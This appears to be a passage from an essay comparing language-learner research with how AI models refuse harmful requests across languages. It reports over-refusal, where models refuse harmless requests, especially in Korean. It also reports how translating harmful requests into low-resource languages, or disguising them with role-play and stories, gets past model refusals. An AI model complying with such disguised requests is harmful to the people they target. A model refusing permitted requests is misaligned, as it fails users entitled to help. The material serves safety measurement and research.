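Ivanova counted every answer that was not a refusal as compliance, including irrelevant ones, so the 92% for Tajik does not mean that Qwen gave useful help with 92% of harmful requests. In Belarusian, the model failed to refuse about 24% of requests but gave harmful answers to only 16%. The difference is probably larger in Tajik and Bashkir, where the model is less proficient.

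An older experiment shows how much this can matter. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, sorted GPT-4's answers to translated harmful requests into harmful, harmless (refusals) and irrelevant. They reported two rates:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\text{irrelevant}}{\text{all}}, \qquad H = \frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{harmful} + \text{harmless}}$$

$F$ is the share of requests to which the model gave a relevant response, and $H$ is the share of those responses that were harmful, so $F \times H$ is the share of all requests that got a harmful response. In Igbo, $F$ was 72% and $H$ was 38%, so GPT-4 gave harmful responses to about 27% of requests (0.72 × 0.38). The table shows the same calculation for five languages, in per cent.

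| Language | Refused | Harmful | Irrelevant | Anything but a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turkish | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Armenian | 61 | 21 | 18 | 39 |
| Igbo | 45 | 27 | 28 | 55 |
| Kamba | 47 | 18 | 35 | 53 |

By Ivanova's measure, GPT-4 would have done about equally badly in Igbo and in Kamba, a language of Kenya. But it gave harmful answers to 50% more requests in Igbo than in Kamba. Less exposure to a language therefore doesn't necessarily lead to more harm, because a model that knows the language poorly is also less able to help, as Nawal and colleagues found with their smaller models.

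The same figures suggest that exposure to a language matters more than its distance from English. Turkish and Chinese have no known relation to English, but GPT-4 refused almost every request in them. Armenian and Urdu are Indo-European, like English, but Shen and colleagues class them as low-resource, and about a quarter of GPT-4's relevant responses in each were harmful.

Shen and colleagues also tested Llama 2 before and after safety training. Before training, $H$ was almost the same in high-resource and low-resource languages, at 77.4% and 80.4%. In the official chat version, it was 35.6% and 57.0%. The gap appeared because safety training helped less in low-resource languages, though it still helped considerably. This looks like a learner getting less help from a distant first language, as when an English speaker recognises *Wasser* in German but not *mizu* in Japanese. It does not look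 like negative transfer, because nothing here suggests that English refusals made the model worse at refusing in Igbo.

Shen and colleagues concluded that the cause was too little low-resource text in pretraining. To support this, they gave the same safety training to Llama 2 and to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further training on multilingual text. ALMA's rate was 2.4 points lower in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between them stayed at 13.2 points. The extra multilingual text may have improved the model a little overall, but it did not make refusals generalise more evenly.

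### A regression with one variable missing

Kanepajs and colleagues tested the effect of exposure statistically. They gave five models 100 harmful requests in each of the 24 official languages of the European Union, and related the models' compliance to each language's share of Common Crawl:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log s$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model complies, $s$ is the language's share of the archive, and $\beta_1$ measures how compliance changes with that share. A negative $\beta_1$ means models comply more in languages with less text.

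The effect was statistically significant for only two models, GPT-4o ($\beta_1 = -0.15$) and Mistral Large 2 ($\beta_1 = -0.19$). If the logarithms are natural, the odds that Mistral's model complies are $10^{0.19}$, or about 1.5, times as high in a language with a tenth of the text, which would raise a compliance rate of 6% to about 9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed weaker effects in the same direction, and Llama 3.1 405B showed a weak one in the opposite direction. With 100 requests per language, these three effects could easily be due to chance. Translation also caused some errors. Of 19 Latvian requests that Kanepajs and colleagues counted as harmful and answered, two had become harmless in translation.

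The equation has no term for distance, so it can't compare the two explanations. If languages with less text also tend to be further from English, $\beta_1$ includes part of any effect of distance. One could add a distance term, but EU languages are a poor sample for estimating it, since all but four (Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian and Maltese) are Indo-European and all but Greek and Bulgarian use the Latin alphabet.

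### Sixty languages and eight models

A much larger comparison, covering 59 languages besides English, appeared in October 2026. Neuwinger and colleagues took 200 harmful English requests, removed the words that made each one harmful, translated the remaining template, and filled the blanks with suitable terms in the new language. They also made localised versions that referred to real groups, institutions and events from the relevant country. The table gives harmful compliance rates in per cent, and its last two columns are averages across languages.

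| Model | Original English requests | English templates | Translated | Localised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 11.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 5.3 | 13.0 | 6.0 |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 12.2 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 |

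The English templates are the fairer baseline because they went through the same process as the translations. Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, refused almost all harmful requests in English but answered about one in seven in other languages. Qwen refused nearly all of them in every language. Llama complied more often in English than in 44 of the other 59 languages. This contradicts both the prediction based on distance from English and the one based on amount of text, since both imply that compliance should be lowest in English.

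Even the direction of the gap can depend on the requests. On the first set, Gemma complied less often in translation than in the original English. On a second set of 500 requests in 44 languages, its compliance rose from 0.8% in English to 3.2% in translation. Many of the requests in the second set were more elaborate attempts to get round refusals.

The results for individual languages test the two predictions more directly. The next table averages the researchers' figures over pairs of languages, grouped by how close they are to English and how much text they have.

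| Languages | Olmo 3.1 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Apertus 1.5 8B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close, much text (German, Dutch) | 5.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| Close, little text (Icelandic, Luxembourgish) | 15.8 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| Distant, much text (Chinese, Japanese) | 6.4 | 9.8 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Distant, little text (Yoruba, Zulu) | 16.0 | 11.8 | 12.3 | 5.0 |

Olmo's figures are almost exactly what exposure predicts. Scarce text added about ten percentage points whether the language was close to English or distant from it, and distance added about one point or less. In Llama, distance added eight or nine points and scarce text only two or three. Apertus 1.5 had serious problems only in languages that were both distant and short of text, and Gemma's rates barely varied.

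Eight languages are a small sample, and a different choice would give somewhat different numbers, but the contrast between Olmo and Llama holds across all 59. Llama complied with 4.4% of requests in Indo-European languages and 7.0% in the others, while Olmo's averages were about 13% and 14%. Llama also averaged 8.0% in languages with non-Latin alphabets and 4.0% in those with the Latin alphabet, while Olmo's averages differed by less than two points.

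The length of the Foreign Service Institute's courses is another measure of distance, based on learners. In the four languages with 88-week courses, Olmo complied with an average of 10.5% of requests and Apertus 1.5 with about 0.6%, both below their averages for all languages. Llama complied clearly more often than its average, at 8.5%, and Apertus 8B slightly more often, at 11.1%. Swahili takes English speakers less than half as long to learn as Chinese, yet Apertus 1.5 complied with 8.4% of requests in Swahili and 0.1% in Chinese, and Llama with 10.5% and 5.0%.

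Exposure also leaves some results unexplained. Olmo complied with about 23% of requests in Latvian and Lithuanian but only 8% in Amharic and 15% in Zulu, even though Amharic and Zulu have less text. Perhaps Olmo's Latvian is good enough to produce a usable scam message and its Amharic is not. That would fit Shen and colleagues' findings, but Neuwinger and colleagues did not report irrelevant answers separately.

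### Pairs of similar languages

Hindi and Urdu are roughly equally distant from English because they are nearly the same language in speech, but they use different scripts and Urdu has less text. Olmo complied with 18.5% of requests in Hindi and 24.0% in Urdu, and Llama with 5.6% and 9.6%. Since distance cannot explain these differences, they could come from script or exposure or, in Llama's case, from Meta's official support for Hindi.

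Galician and Basque are both regional languages of Spain, and they probably have similar amounts of text, small compared with Spanish. Galician is closely related to Spanish and Portuguese, while Basque has no known relatives. All eight models complied more in Basque than in Galician. Olmo's rates were 4.8% in Galician and 18.2% in Basque, and Gemma's were 3.9% and 10.3%. In this pair, something like distance seems to matter when exposure is roughly equal, but it may be distance from Spanish and Portuguese rather than from English.

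Similarly, someone who speaks English and Spanish and learns Portuguese will rely heavily on Spanish, even if English is their first language. Odlin's broad definition of transfer covers such cases. But a related language with plenty of data does not always help a model refuse. Olmo complied with 19.2% of requests in Belarusian but 5.7% in closely related Russian, and with 15.4% in Luxembourgish but 3.9% in German.

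### Local references

Most models complied less with the localised requests than with the translated ones. Lado's work might suggest the opposite, since he compared cultures as well as grammars and expected learners to misunderstand customs that differ from their own. A model trained to refuse mainly American examples might likewise fail to recognise a request that involves a local extremist group. But the researchers had sometimes rephrased a request to fit the local name, which may have made it less effective at getting a harmful answer. When they compared requests that were otherwise identical, local and generic terms led to harmful answers about equally often.

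Similar rates can conceal failures on different requests, though. With the wording fixed, fewer than half of the requests that got a harmful answer in at least one version got one in both, so a developer who tested only translations would miss many failures. The averages also hide large differences between languages. Localisation made almost no difference to Apertus 1.5's compliance overall, but raised it from 11.1% to 38.6% in Hausa and from 3.7% to 17.2% in Amharic. The effects of scarce text and unfamiliar references may add up in these languages, because a model trained on little Hausa text has probably also been trained on little about the groups and events that matter to Hausa speakers.

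### Smaller gaps in newer models

In leading models, there may be little gap left to explain. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the requests from MultiJail, the benchmark that helped to establish the problem in 2023. Across all the models, the harmful compliance rate was 22.2% in four high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese) and 24.5% in three low-resource ones (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). The difference was not statistically significant.

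That average combines models with very different gaps. For GPT-5.2, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was half a percentage point or less. The paper's text says Google's models were within one point too, but its figures show Gemini 3 Pro complying 2.8 points more often in the low-resource languages. The gap was 8.8 points for Mistral Large 3, 9.4 for LG's EXAONE 3.5 and 17.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. EXAONE 3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B date from 2024, although the paper describes all 13 models as releases from 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 complied slightly less often in the low-resource languages.

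A small gap also does not prove that a model is safe, because the model may often comply with harmful requests in both groups of languages. And MultiJail has been public for years, so developers may have trained on its requests or similar ones.

In Korean, one of the hardest languages for English speakers to learn, the gap depends heavily on the developer. Lee and colleagues also wrote short, direct harmful requests about national security and public safety. Five open models complied about six percentage points more often in Korean than in English, while five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google complied about 4.5 points less often in Korean.

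Distance from English doesn't easily explain why the gaps have shrunk, since Swahili is as far from English as it was in 2023. Something about the models must have changed, such as the amount of text from low-resource languages in their training data, their general ability, or the languages of their refusal examples. Distance could still determine how much of these a model needs, just as an English speaker needs more weeks of classes to reach the same level in Japanese as in Spanish.

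### Can the two predictions be separated?

Distance and exposure are hard to tell apart in the languages where the problem is worst. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) calculated in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* that African languages make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb-2, a large collection of web pages in languages other than English. Russian alone makes up 13.3%. Most African languages are also unrelated to English. Afrikaans, which is closely related to English, has more text than almost any other African language, so a sample of African languages will make both predictions look right.

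Lemofouet and colleagues list uneven pretraining coverage among the main causes of weak safety in low-resource languages, but they also cite a study in which how often requests mixing two languages got past refusals depended partly on the distance between the languages. Both findings could be right, because exposure may determine how distant two languages are inside a model. Similarity inside the model and amount of text were also correlated in Li and colleagues' experiment on toxic text. Related languages may start out closer together in a model and so need less text to connect them, which may help Galician but not Basque.

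For human learners, linguists can measure the distance between a first and second language by comparing grammars and vocabularies, without studying the learners themselves. Lado also named the feature he expected to cause each error, such as the preposition in "on Friday". No comparable feature of Slovenian or Korean grammar explains why a model would answer a request for a scam message. Without such a feature, we can predict from distance only that some languages will be harder than others, and we can predict the same from exposure.

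Researchers could still separate the effects of exposure and linguistic distance by training small models on a large amount of English and smaller, equal amounts of Afrikaans and Japanese, then adding refusal training in English only. If refusal fell short of English by the same amount in both languages, exposure would be enough to explain the gap. If the gap were larger in Japanese, distance would matter, as it does for diplomats learning languages. Repeating the experiment with more Japanese would show how much extra text makes up for the distance.

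A cheaper test would use models that already exist. The developers of Olmo and Apertus have published their training data, so researchers could count the refusal examples and the amount of text in each language, instead of estimating the amount of text from Common Crawl or resource classes. They could then add both counts and a measure of linguistic distance to the equation used by Kanepajs and colleagues. On present evidence, Olmo's gaps would mostly follow the amount of text. Llama's follow distance more closely, but Meta has not published the data needed to test whether distance is the cause.

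## Whether extra caution in another language resembles learners' avoidance

Several leading models refuse more harmful requests in Korean than in English, but this alone may not rule out a safety problem in Korean. Language teachers once judged students in a similar way, by counting their mistakes, and some of the students who made the fewest were avoiding whatever they found hard.

### Students who made few errors

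In 1974 Jacquelyn Schachter counted the relative clauses in English compositions by five groups of students, with 50 compositions from each group. A relative clause describes a noun, as "that I met" does in "the man that I met".

| Students' first language | Relative clauses | With errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | 174 | 43 | 25% |
| Arabic | 154 | 31 | 20% |
| Chinese | 76 | 9 | 12% |
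| Japanese | 63 | 5 | 8% |
| English | 173 | 0 | 0% |

Schachter found that Chinese and Japanese learners of English wrote fewer than half as many relative clauses as Persian and Arabic speakers, and concluded that they were avoiding a structure they found difficult. Contrastive analysis predicts this difficulty, because relative clauses follow the noun in English, Persian and Arabic but come before it in Chinese and Japanese. The Japanese speakers made the fewest errors with relative clauses, so error counts alone would suggest that they found them easiest.

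Dividing errors by attempts does not solve the problem, since a student who writes relative clauses only when sure of them will get most of them right. Ney (1983) recounts in *Error Analysis and Transformational Linguistics* that Schachter and Marianne Celce-Murcia later compared studying errors alone to describing a code of manners from people's breaches of it.

Howard Kleinmann objected to Schachter's explanation in 1977, arguing that learners can only avoid a structure they are able to use. Chasan explains in *Avoidance or Ignorance* (1984) that, by this criterion, Schachter's figures may show difficulty or ignorance rather than avoidance. The Chinese speakers might also have been building English sentences in a Chinese way, without sensing any difficulty. Kellerman and two colleagues concluded in *A second language classic reconsidered* (1992) that the figures neither prove nor disprove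 avoidance.

Chasan tried to separate avoidance from ignorance by testing 16 Spanish speakers in Montreal on the English present perfect ("I have lived"). They first filled in missing verbs in a passage. The present perfect was possible in 208 of their answers, and they chose it in 50, while 16 native speakers chose it 138 times. When Chasan told the learners to use the present perfect, they formed it correctly in 108 of 160 sentences. So they could usually produce the form, though they may not have known when it was appropriate. In letters about their life in Montreal, they used it almost as often as native speakers did, which suggests that any avoidance depended on the task.

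### Three ways to answer few harmful requests

Harmful compliance rates can mislead in the same way. Answering a request is like using a relative clause, and giving a harmful answer is like making an error in one, so a model can make few errors by answering few requests. The invented figures below show three ways a model that answers 20% of harmful requests in English could answer only 5% in Korean.

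| Invented example | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 5% | 75 |
| Korean, better at telling them apart | 95% | 5% | 90 |
| Korean, refuses more of everything | 95% | 40% | 55 |
| Korean, refuses almost everything | 95% | 95% | 0 |

The last column is the first rate minus the second. A model that made no mistakes would score 100, and one that refuses harmless requests as often as harmful ones scores 0.

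The comparison with learners is imperfect here, because refusing a harmful request is the right outcome whatever the reason. Avoiding relative clauses can weaken any composition a learner writes, but a model's excessive caution is a problem for users only when their requests are harmless.

### English and Korean, America and Korea

The most detailed study of extra caution in another language is ROK-FORTRESS, in which Lee and colleagues tested 14 models on 1,235 tasks about weapons, political violence, crime and leaks of sensitive military information. Each task pairs a harmful request with a harmless one on a similar topic. The harmful requests are elaborate and typically disguise their purpose with a role-play, a story or unusual formatting.

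The researchers varied the language and the setting separately. For 565 tasks with no particular setting, they compared an English version with a Korean one. The other 670 tasks refer to specific places, institutions or events, and native Korean speakers helped produce four versions of each. The bank scam, for instance, could involve a bank in Chicago or one in Seoul, with either request in English or Korean.

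Red-teamers, people who look for ways past a model's safeguards, wrote up to seven yes-or-no questions for each task, asking whether an answer contained particular harmful details. Three judge models decided by majority vote. The risk score of an answer is

$$r = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the answer contains detail $i$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_i$ is 1, 2 or 3, depending on how dangerous that kind of detail is. A refusal scores 0. If a task has three details with weights 3, 2 and 1, an answer that contains only the last two scores 50.

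On tasks with no specified setting, risk scores were on average about 10 points lower in Korean than in English. Mistral Large 3 had the largest drop, at 28 points, while Qwen 3 and Gemini 3 Pro had none. Moving the setting from the United States to Korea without changing the language lowered scores by about another 4 points. In two Korean models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, switching the language to Korean changed scores by 7 or 8 points less when the setting was already Korean.

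The judges agreed with human raters less on Korean translations than on English originals, which could have distorted the comparison. But when people rated answers to 97 of the tasks, all five models they checked scored lower in Korean, although the difference was statistically significant for only two.

Lee and colleagues then reduced every harmful request to one or two plain sentences and recorded whether the models answered. The models complied with only 9.6% of requests, and the average difference between English and Korean shrank to 0.9 percentage points. But closed and open models differed in opposite directions. The five closed models, available only through their developers' services, complied 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English, while the five open models complied 6.0 points more often. Among the four Korean models, compliance was 15.0 points lower in Korean for HyperCLOVA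 X and 7.1 points lower for Kanana 2, while K-EXAONE and Solar Open showed almost no difference.

The fall from 10 points to 0.9 is partly due to a change of measure, from how much harmful detail the answers contained to whether the models answered at all. Refusal rates allow a fairer comparison. With the elaborate prompts, the closed models refused 4.7 points more often in Korean, about the same as with plain requests. Simplifying the requests reversed the effect in the open models, which refused 3.3 points more often in Korean with elaborate prompts but 6.0 points less often with plain ones.

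### Prompts that suit English, or Korean as a sign of risk

Lee and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the elaborate prompts were tailored to English. Red-teamers had refined them against American models, and a disguise that depends on exact wording may stop working in translation. If so, removing the disguise should remove Korean's apparent advantage, and in the open models it did.

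If this explanation is right, translation should have weakened the prompts most against GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models, because the red-teamers had practised on those. But among answers that were not refusals, scores fell by 28 points in Mistral Large 3 and 16 in DeepSeek V3.2, compared with 4 in GPT-5.2, and they did not fall in Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2's score started lower, so it had less room to fall. The red-teamers may also have fitted the prompts to English in general rather than to particular models.

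The second explanation is that some models treat Korean itself as a sign of risk. This would account for the closed models' caution even with plain requests. If it is right, they should also refuse harmless requests more often in Korean, and they did. The table gives refusal rates in per cent for the elaborate prompts and their harmless counterparts.

| Models and language | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Difference |
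|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, English | 61.2 | 7.0 | 54.2 |
| Closed, Korean | 65.9 | 11.3 | 54.6 |
| Open, English | 23.2 | 4.6 | 18.6 |
| Open, Korean | 26.5 | 5.9 | 20.6 |

In the closed models, refusals of harmless requests rose by 4.3 points, almost as much as refusals of harmful ones. The models became more cautious in Korean but not noticeably better at telling the two kinds of request apart. This is a mild version of the invented model that refuses more of everything. In the open models, the gap between the two refusal rates grew by 2 points, which is also a small improvement.

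When the setting was Korean as well, the closed models refused 14.7% of harmless requests, about twice the English rate. That figure covers only the 670 tasks with a particular setting, so the kind of task may explain some of the increase. The researchers also wrote the harmless requests to be borderline, so the models would refuse ordinary requests in Korean, such as asking for a recipe, far less often.

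Extra refusals do not explain all of the lower risk scores. Lee and colleagues still found significantly lower scores in Korean for 12 of the 14 models when they left refusals out. They take this as evidence that the Korean answers were less harmful, but part of the drop may come from which requests the models still answered. The closed models answered about an eighth fewer of the elaborate requests in Korean. If the requests they stopped answering were the most dangerous ones, the remaining answers would score lower on average even if each was as harmful as its English counterpart. Schachter's Japanese speakers may have kept their error rate to 8% in a similar way, by attempting only the easier clauses.

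This cannot explain much of the drop in the open models, which refused only slightly more often in Korean but whose remaining answers scored about 13 points lower. Those answers must have contained less harmful detail, either because the disguises worked less well or because the models knew less or expressed less in Korean. Answer length does not show which explanation is right. The Korean answers had about half as many characters as the English ones, since each Korean character represents a whole syllable, but they had more tokens.

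Other research on Korean partly conflicts with this result. Lee and colleagues cite a benchmark called CAGE, on which prompts adapted to Korean culture got more harmful answers than direct translations. CAGE's prompts came from a language model and covered broader kinds of harm, so both results may be right. On another benchmark, KSAFE-MM, HyperCLOVA X gave the fewest harmful answers but refused most often on the questions specific to Korea.

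### Harmless requests in dozens of languages

Korean has plenty of digital text, so it may not be typical. Neuwinger and colleagues tested eight models with harmful and harmless requests in many more languages. They built each harmless request from the same template as a harmful one and changed only the words that made it dangerous. The table shows average rates in per cent, with models ordered by how rarely they answered harmful requests.

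| Model | Harmful answered, 44 languages | Harmless refused, 44 languages | Harmless refused, 60 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.3 | 17.0 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.5 | 45.1 | 31.8 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.8 | 29.6 | 25.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.6 | 12.8 | 7.7 |
| Apertus 8B | 10.5 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 10.7 | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| Apertus 70B | 14.2 | 7.5 | 5.3 |

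Qwen and GPT-OSS both answered almost no harmful requests, but GPT-OSS refused far more harmless ones than Qwen did. Apertus 1.5 looks much safer than the older Apertus 8B on harmful requests alone, but it also refused more than twice as many harmless ones. Its low harmful compliance rates in languages such as Chinese may therefore partly reflect general caution. Harmful requests mislabelled as harmless probably inflate the over-refusal rates of all eight models.

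These are averages across languages, and a single language can differ greatly from them, as Irish did in the same researchers' training experiment. Two other benchmarks, LinguaSafe and MORBench, measure how often models refuse harmless requests in several languages. But MORBench leaves out low-resource languages, and Neuwinger and colleagues point out that neither benchmark pairs harmful and harmless versions of the same request.

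Further training can lower harmful compliance with or without increasing over-refusal. Neuwinger and colleagues trained several models on the same multilingual mix of refusals and helpful answers, then applied preference training. In the 60 languages, Olmo 3 7B became much more cautious. Its harmful compliance fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. Apertus 8B got better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, as its harmful compliance fell from 10.3% to 1.4% and its over-refusal fell from 10.3% to 6.3%.

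### Whether a model senses that a language is difficult

Schachter's students and the more cautious models both have low error counts that hide missing answers. For this to be avoidance as Kleinmann defines it, a model would also have to be able to answer, sense that answering is difficult in that language, and choose to do something else.

The closed models were able to answer harmless requests in Korean, since they answered almost 89% of them. Refusing is an odd substitute for answering, though. A learner who avoids "the man that I met was tall" can still say "I met a man. He was tall," whereas a refusal conveys none of what the user wanted. Refusal is closer to what Tamás Váradi called message abandonment, which Chasan describes as learners saying nothing rather than risking a mistake. The open models' less detailed answers in Korean may correspond to Váradi's message adjustment, in which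 learners settle for saying something more general.

It is harder to find out whether a model senses difficulty. This is also hard with people, because learners hide their avoidance (*Doing conversation analysis*, 2024) and researchers usually have to ask them about it. The nearest equivalent for a model is reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Lee and colleagues examined 1,048 cases in which a model refused a request in one language and complied in the other. In 68% of these, it refused in Korean.

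Lee and colleagues had another model check the cases with visible reasoning for signs that the first model had recognised the disguise. It found such signs in the reasoning or the answer in about two thirds of the cases where the refusal was in Korean, and in about half of those where it was in English. They suggest that models act more reliably on what they recognise when working in Korean. But each label covers the English and Korean versions together, so it does not show in which language the model recognised the disguise. Recognising a disguise also has little to do with learners' avoidance. A student avoids relative clauses because she doubts her own English, not because a question looks suspicious.

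Nawal and colleagues' smaller models came closer to learners' avoidance when they had to answer in Chinese or Hindi and sometimes cited language difficulties. But a model can write that its Hindi is poor without having assessed its Hindi. A link between refusals and some measure of the model's uncertainty would be better evidence. Researchers could check whether the harmless Korean requests a model refuses are mostly ones it also paraphrases or translates poorly. If it refuses the easy ones just as often, difficulty doesn't explain the refusals.

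Developers built the Korean models with Korean in mind, so these models should be less likely to hold back out of uncertainty in Korean than in most other languages. Yet HyperCLOVA X complied with plain harmful requests far less often in Korean than in English. Its developer, Naver, may have given it more refusal examples in Korean. In that case, its extra caution would come from more training, whereas learners avoid structures they have not mastered.

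Results from low-resource languages are even clearer evidence against the comparison with avoidance. Learners can be expected to avoid most where they are least sure of themselves, so a model that behaved like them would refuse most often in the languages it knows worst. But in Ivanova's experiment, Qwen2.5-14B refused far less often in Bashkir and Tajik than in English.

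## How refusals are worded and which requests are thought to deserve one

Refusing politely is one of the harder things to do in a foreign language, so second-language researchers have studied refusals. They have often found that learners refuse in the new language much as they would in their own. Researchers can use this work to check whether a model's manner of refusing in English also carries over to other languages.

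### Twelve situations that call for a refusal

Many later studies build on a 1990 study by Leslie Beebe, Tomoko Takahashi and Robin Uliss-Weltz. They compared 20 Japanese people writing in Japanese, another 20 Japanese people writing in English, and 20 Americans writing in English. Everyone completed 12 written dialogues, each with a gap that only a refusal would fit. In one, a boss invites an employee to a party, and in another, a cleaner offers to pay for a vase she has broken. The dialogues included requests, invitations, offers and suggestions from people of higher, equal and lower status.

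The researchers then split each refusal into parts, called semantic formulas, according to what each part does. They used 33 categories, as Sadler and Eröz explain in *I Refuse You!* *The Development of Pragmatic Competence by Japanese Learners of English* (Takahashi and Beebe, 1987) illustrates the coding with a refusal of a friend's dinner invitation.

| Part of the refusal | Formula |
|---|---|
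| "I'm sorry" | Regret |
| "I have theater tickets that night" | Excuse |
| "Maybe we could come by later for a drink" | Alternative |

This coding makes refusals in different languages comparable, and the learners' English resembled Japanese in the order, frequency and content of its formulas. Americans typically began with something positive, such as "I'd love to", then expressed regret and gave an excuse. With people of equal status, the Japanese respondents usually began with an apology or regret and went straight to the excuse, whichever language they were writing in. In both languages, they expressed regret more often than Americans to people of higher status and less often to people of lower status. Their excuses were also vaguer than American ones, and they tended to console the cleaner with a general truth such as "To err is human".

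The evidence is less clear than this summary suggests. In *Transfer in Interlanguage Pragmatics*, Satomi Takahashi (2000) criticises Beebe and her co-authors, one of whom is a different Takahashi, for judging similarity by rough estimates instead of statistical tests. Part of the resemblance may also come from translation. Japanese has separate expressions for apology and regret, but both can become "I'm sorry" in English, so a learner who begins with those words could be apologising or expressing regret.

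Not all learners differ much from native speakers in how they refuse. Sadler and Eröz gave the same questionnaire to ten Americans, ten Lao speakers and ten Turkish speakers, who all answered in English. All three groups relied most on excuses and explanations, and their first language seemed to matter only in some cases.

### Carrying over expressions and carrying over norms

Satomi Takahashi recounts that Gabriele Kasper divided pragmatic transfer into two kinds in 1992. In pragmalinguistic transfer, the force or politeness of an expression in the first language affects how a learner uses or understands its counterpart in the second. German learners of English, for example, often apologise with "excuse me" where "sorry" would be better, because the German counterpart of "excuse me" works as an apology.

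Takahashi and Beebe tell a story about a similar problem. President Nixon asked the Japanese prime minister, Satō, to limit textile exports, and Satō answered *zensho shimasu*. The literal translation was "I'll take care of it", but from a Japanese politician the phrase is a polite refusal. Nixon was angry when nothing happened.

Sociopragmatic transfer concerns the learner's judgement of the situation, including whether to refuse at all. Sadler and Eröz give the example of a guest from a culture in which people politely decline food twice before accepting the third offer. At an American's house, he turns down cake twice and goes home hungry. His English is grammatical, but he and his host differ on what a refusal means.

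A model would show pragmalinguistic transfer if it refused in Japanese with wording that suits English. It would show sociopragmatic transfer if it refused the requests that English speakers consider harmful, even where Japanese speakers would disagree.

### Do better speakers transfer more?

Transfer of grammar tends to decrease as learners improve. Takahashi and Beebe predicted that transfer in refusals would first increase, because beginners lack the vocabulary to refuse in English the way they would in Japanese, and would decrease only as learners approached native level.

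To test this, the researchers gave the questionnaire to 20 Japanese learners in Japan and 20 in New York, half of them undergraduates and half graduate students. For each situation, the researchers judged whether a group's usual order of formulas resembled Japanese, American English, both or neither. The table shows the number of each judgement.

| Learners | Like Japanese | Like American English | Like both | Like neither |
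|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates in Japan | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Graduate students in Japan | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Undergraduates in New York | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Graduate students in New York | 2 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

Learners in Japan followed Japanese patterns more often than those in New York, which makes sense because they had less contact with Americans. The evidence for an effect of proficiency is much weaker. Takahashi and Beebe detected no real difference in proficiency between the two groups in Japan. In New York, the graduate students were clearly more proficient than the undergraduates, but they matched Japanese in only one more situation and American English in five more.

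Takahashi and Beebe therefore relied mainly on tone. An undergraduate in New York refused the boss's invitation with "I'm very very sorry, I can't go." A graduate student wrote of being "very delighted and honored" to be asked. Japanese speakers often mention honour in refusals of this kind, so the graduate student does seem to have brought something over from Japanese.

They also pointed out that the undergraduates used direct expressions such as "I can't" more often, an average of 6.0 times per person over the 12 situations, compared with 3.7 for the graduate students. They took the lower figure as a sign of Japanese politeness. But Americans averaged 4.1 and Japanese people writing in Japanese averaged 2.1, so the graduate students' average was closer to the Americans'.

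Better support came from *Pragmatic transfer and proficiency in refusals of Korean EFL learners*, a Boston University doctoral thesis that compared 111 learners at three proficiency levels. Beginners' refusals were short and abrupt, unlike those of either Korean or English speakers. Advanced learners' refusals were the most like Korean ones, but they were sometimes longer than those of either group of native speakers because they combined formulas from both languages.

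Maeshiba, Yoshinaga and colleagues (1993), in *Transfer and Proficiency in Interlanguage Apologizing*, found the reverse for apologies among 30 intermediate and 30 advanced Japanese learners of English in Hawaii. They used a stricter definition of negative transfer, counting it only where the learners' English differed significantly from native speakers' English in a way that matched how Japanese differs from English. By Satomi Takahashi's count, the intermediate learners showed negative transfer in six instances and the advanced learners in two.

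In one of the 20 situations, a restaurant customer spills food on a waiter, and in another the waiter spills food on the customer. About three quarters of Americans strengthened the apology in both cases, for instance with "I'm terribly sorry". Among Japanese speakers answering in Japanese, 50% did so as the waiter but only 20% as the customer. When the learners answered as the customer in English, 23% of the intermediate group and 43% of the advanced group strengthened the apology. Japanese ideas about status still influenced the advanced learners, but less than they influenced the intermediate learners.

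Other studies also disagree about how proficiency affects transfer. Satomi Takahashi cites a 1992 study by Mary Ann Robinson in which less proficient Japanese learners of English were more influenced by Japanese ways of refusing. Takahashi's own study of requests, *Pragmatic Transferability* (1996), found no clear relationship between proficiency and transfer.

The setting may explain part of the disagreement. Maeshiba's learners were studying in Hawaii, where the advanced ones could hear how Americans apologise, while the Korean study was of learners of English as a foreign language, who usually have less contact with native speakers. Takahashi and Beebe's predicted rise and fall could also explain both results, if the Korean learners were on the rising part of the curve and the learners in Hawaii on the falling part. But that explanation can fit almost any result unless researchers measure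 all the learners on the same scale.

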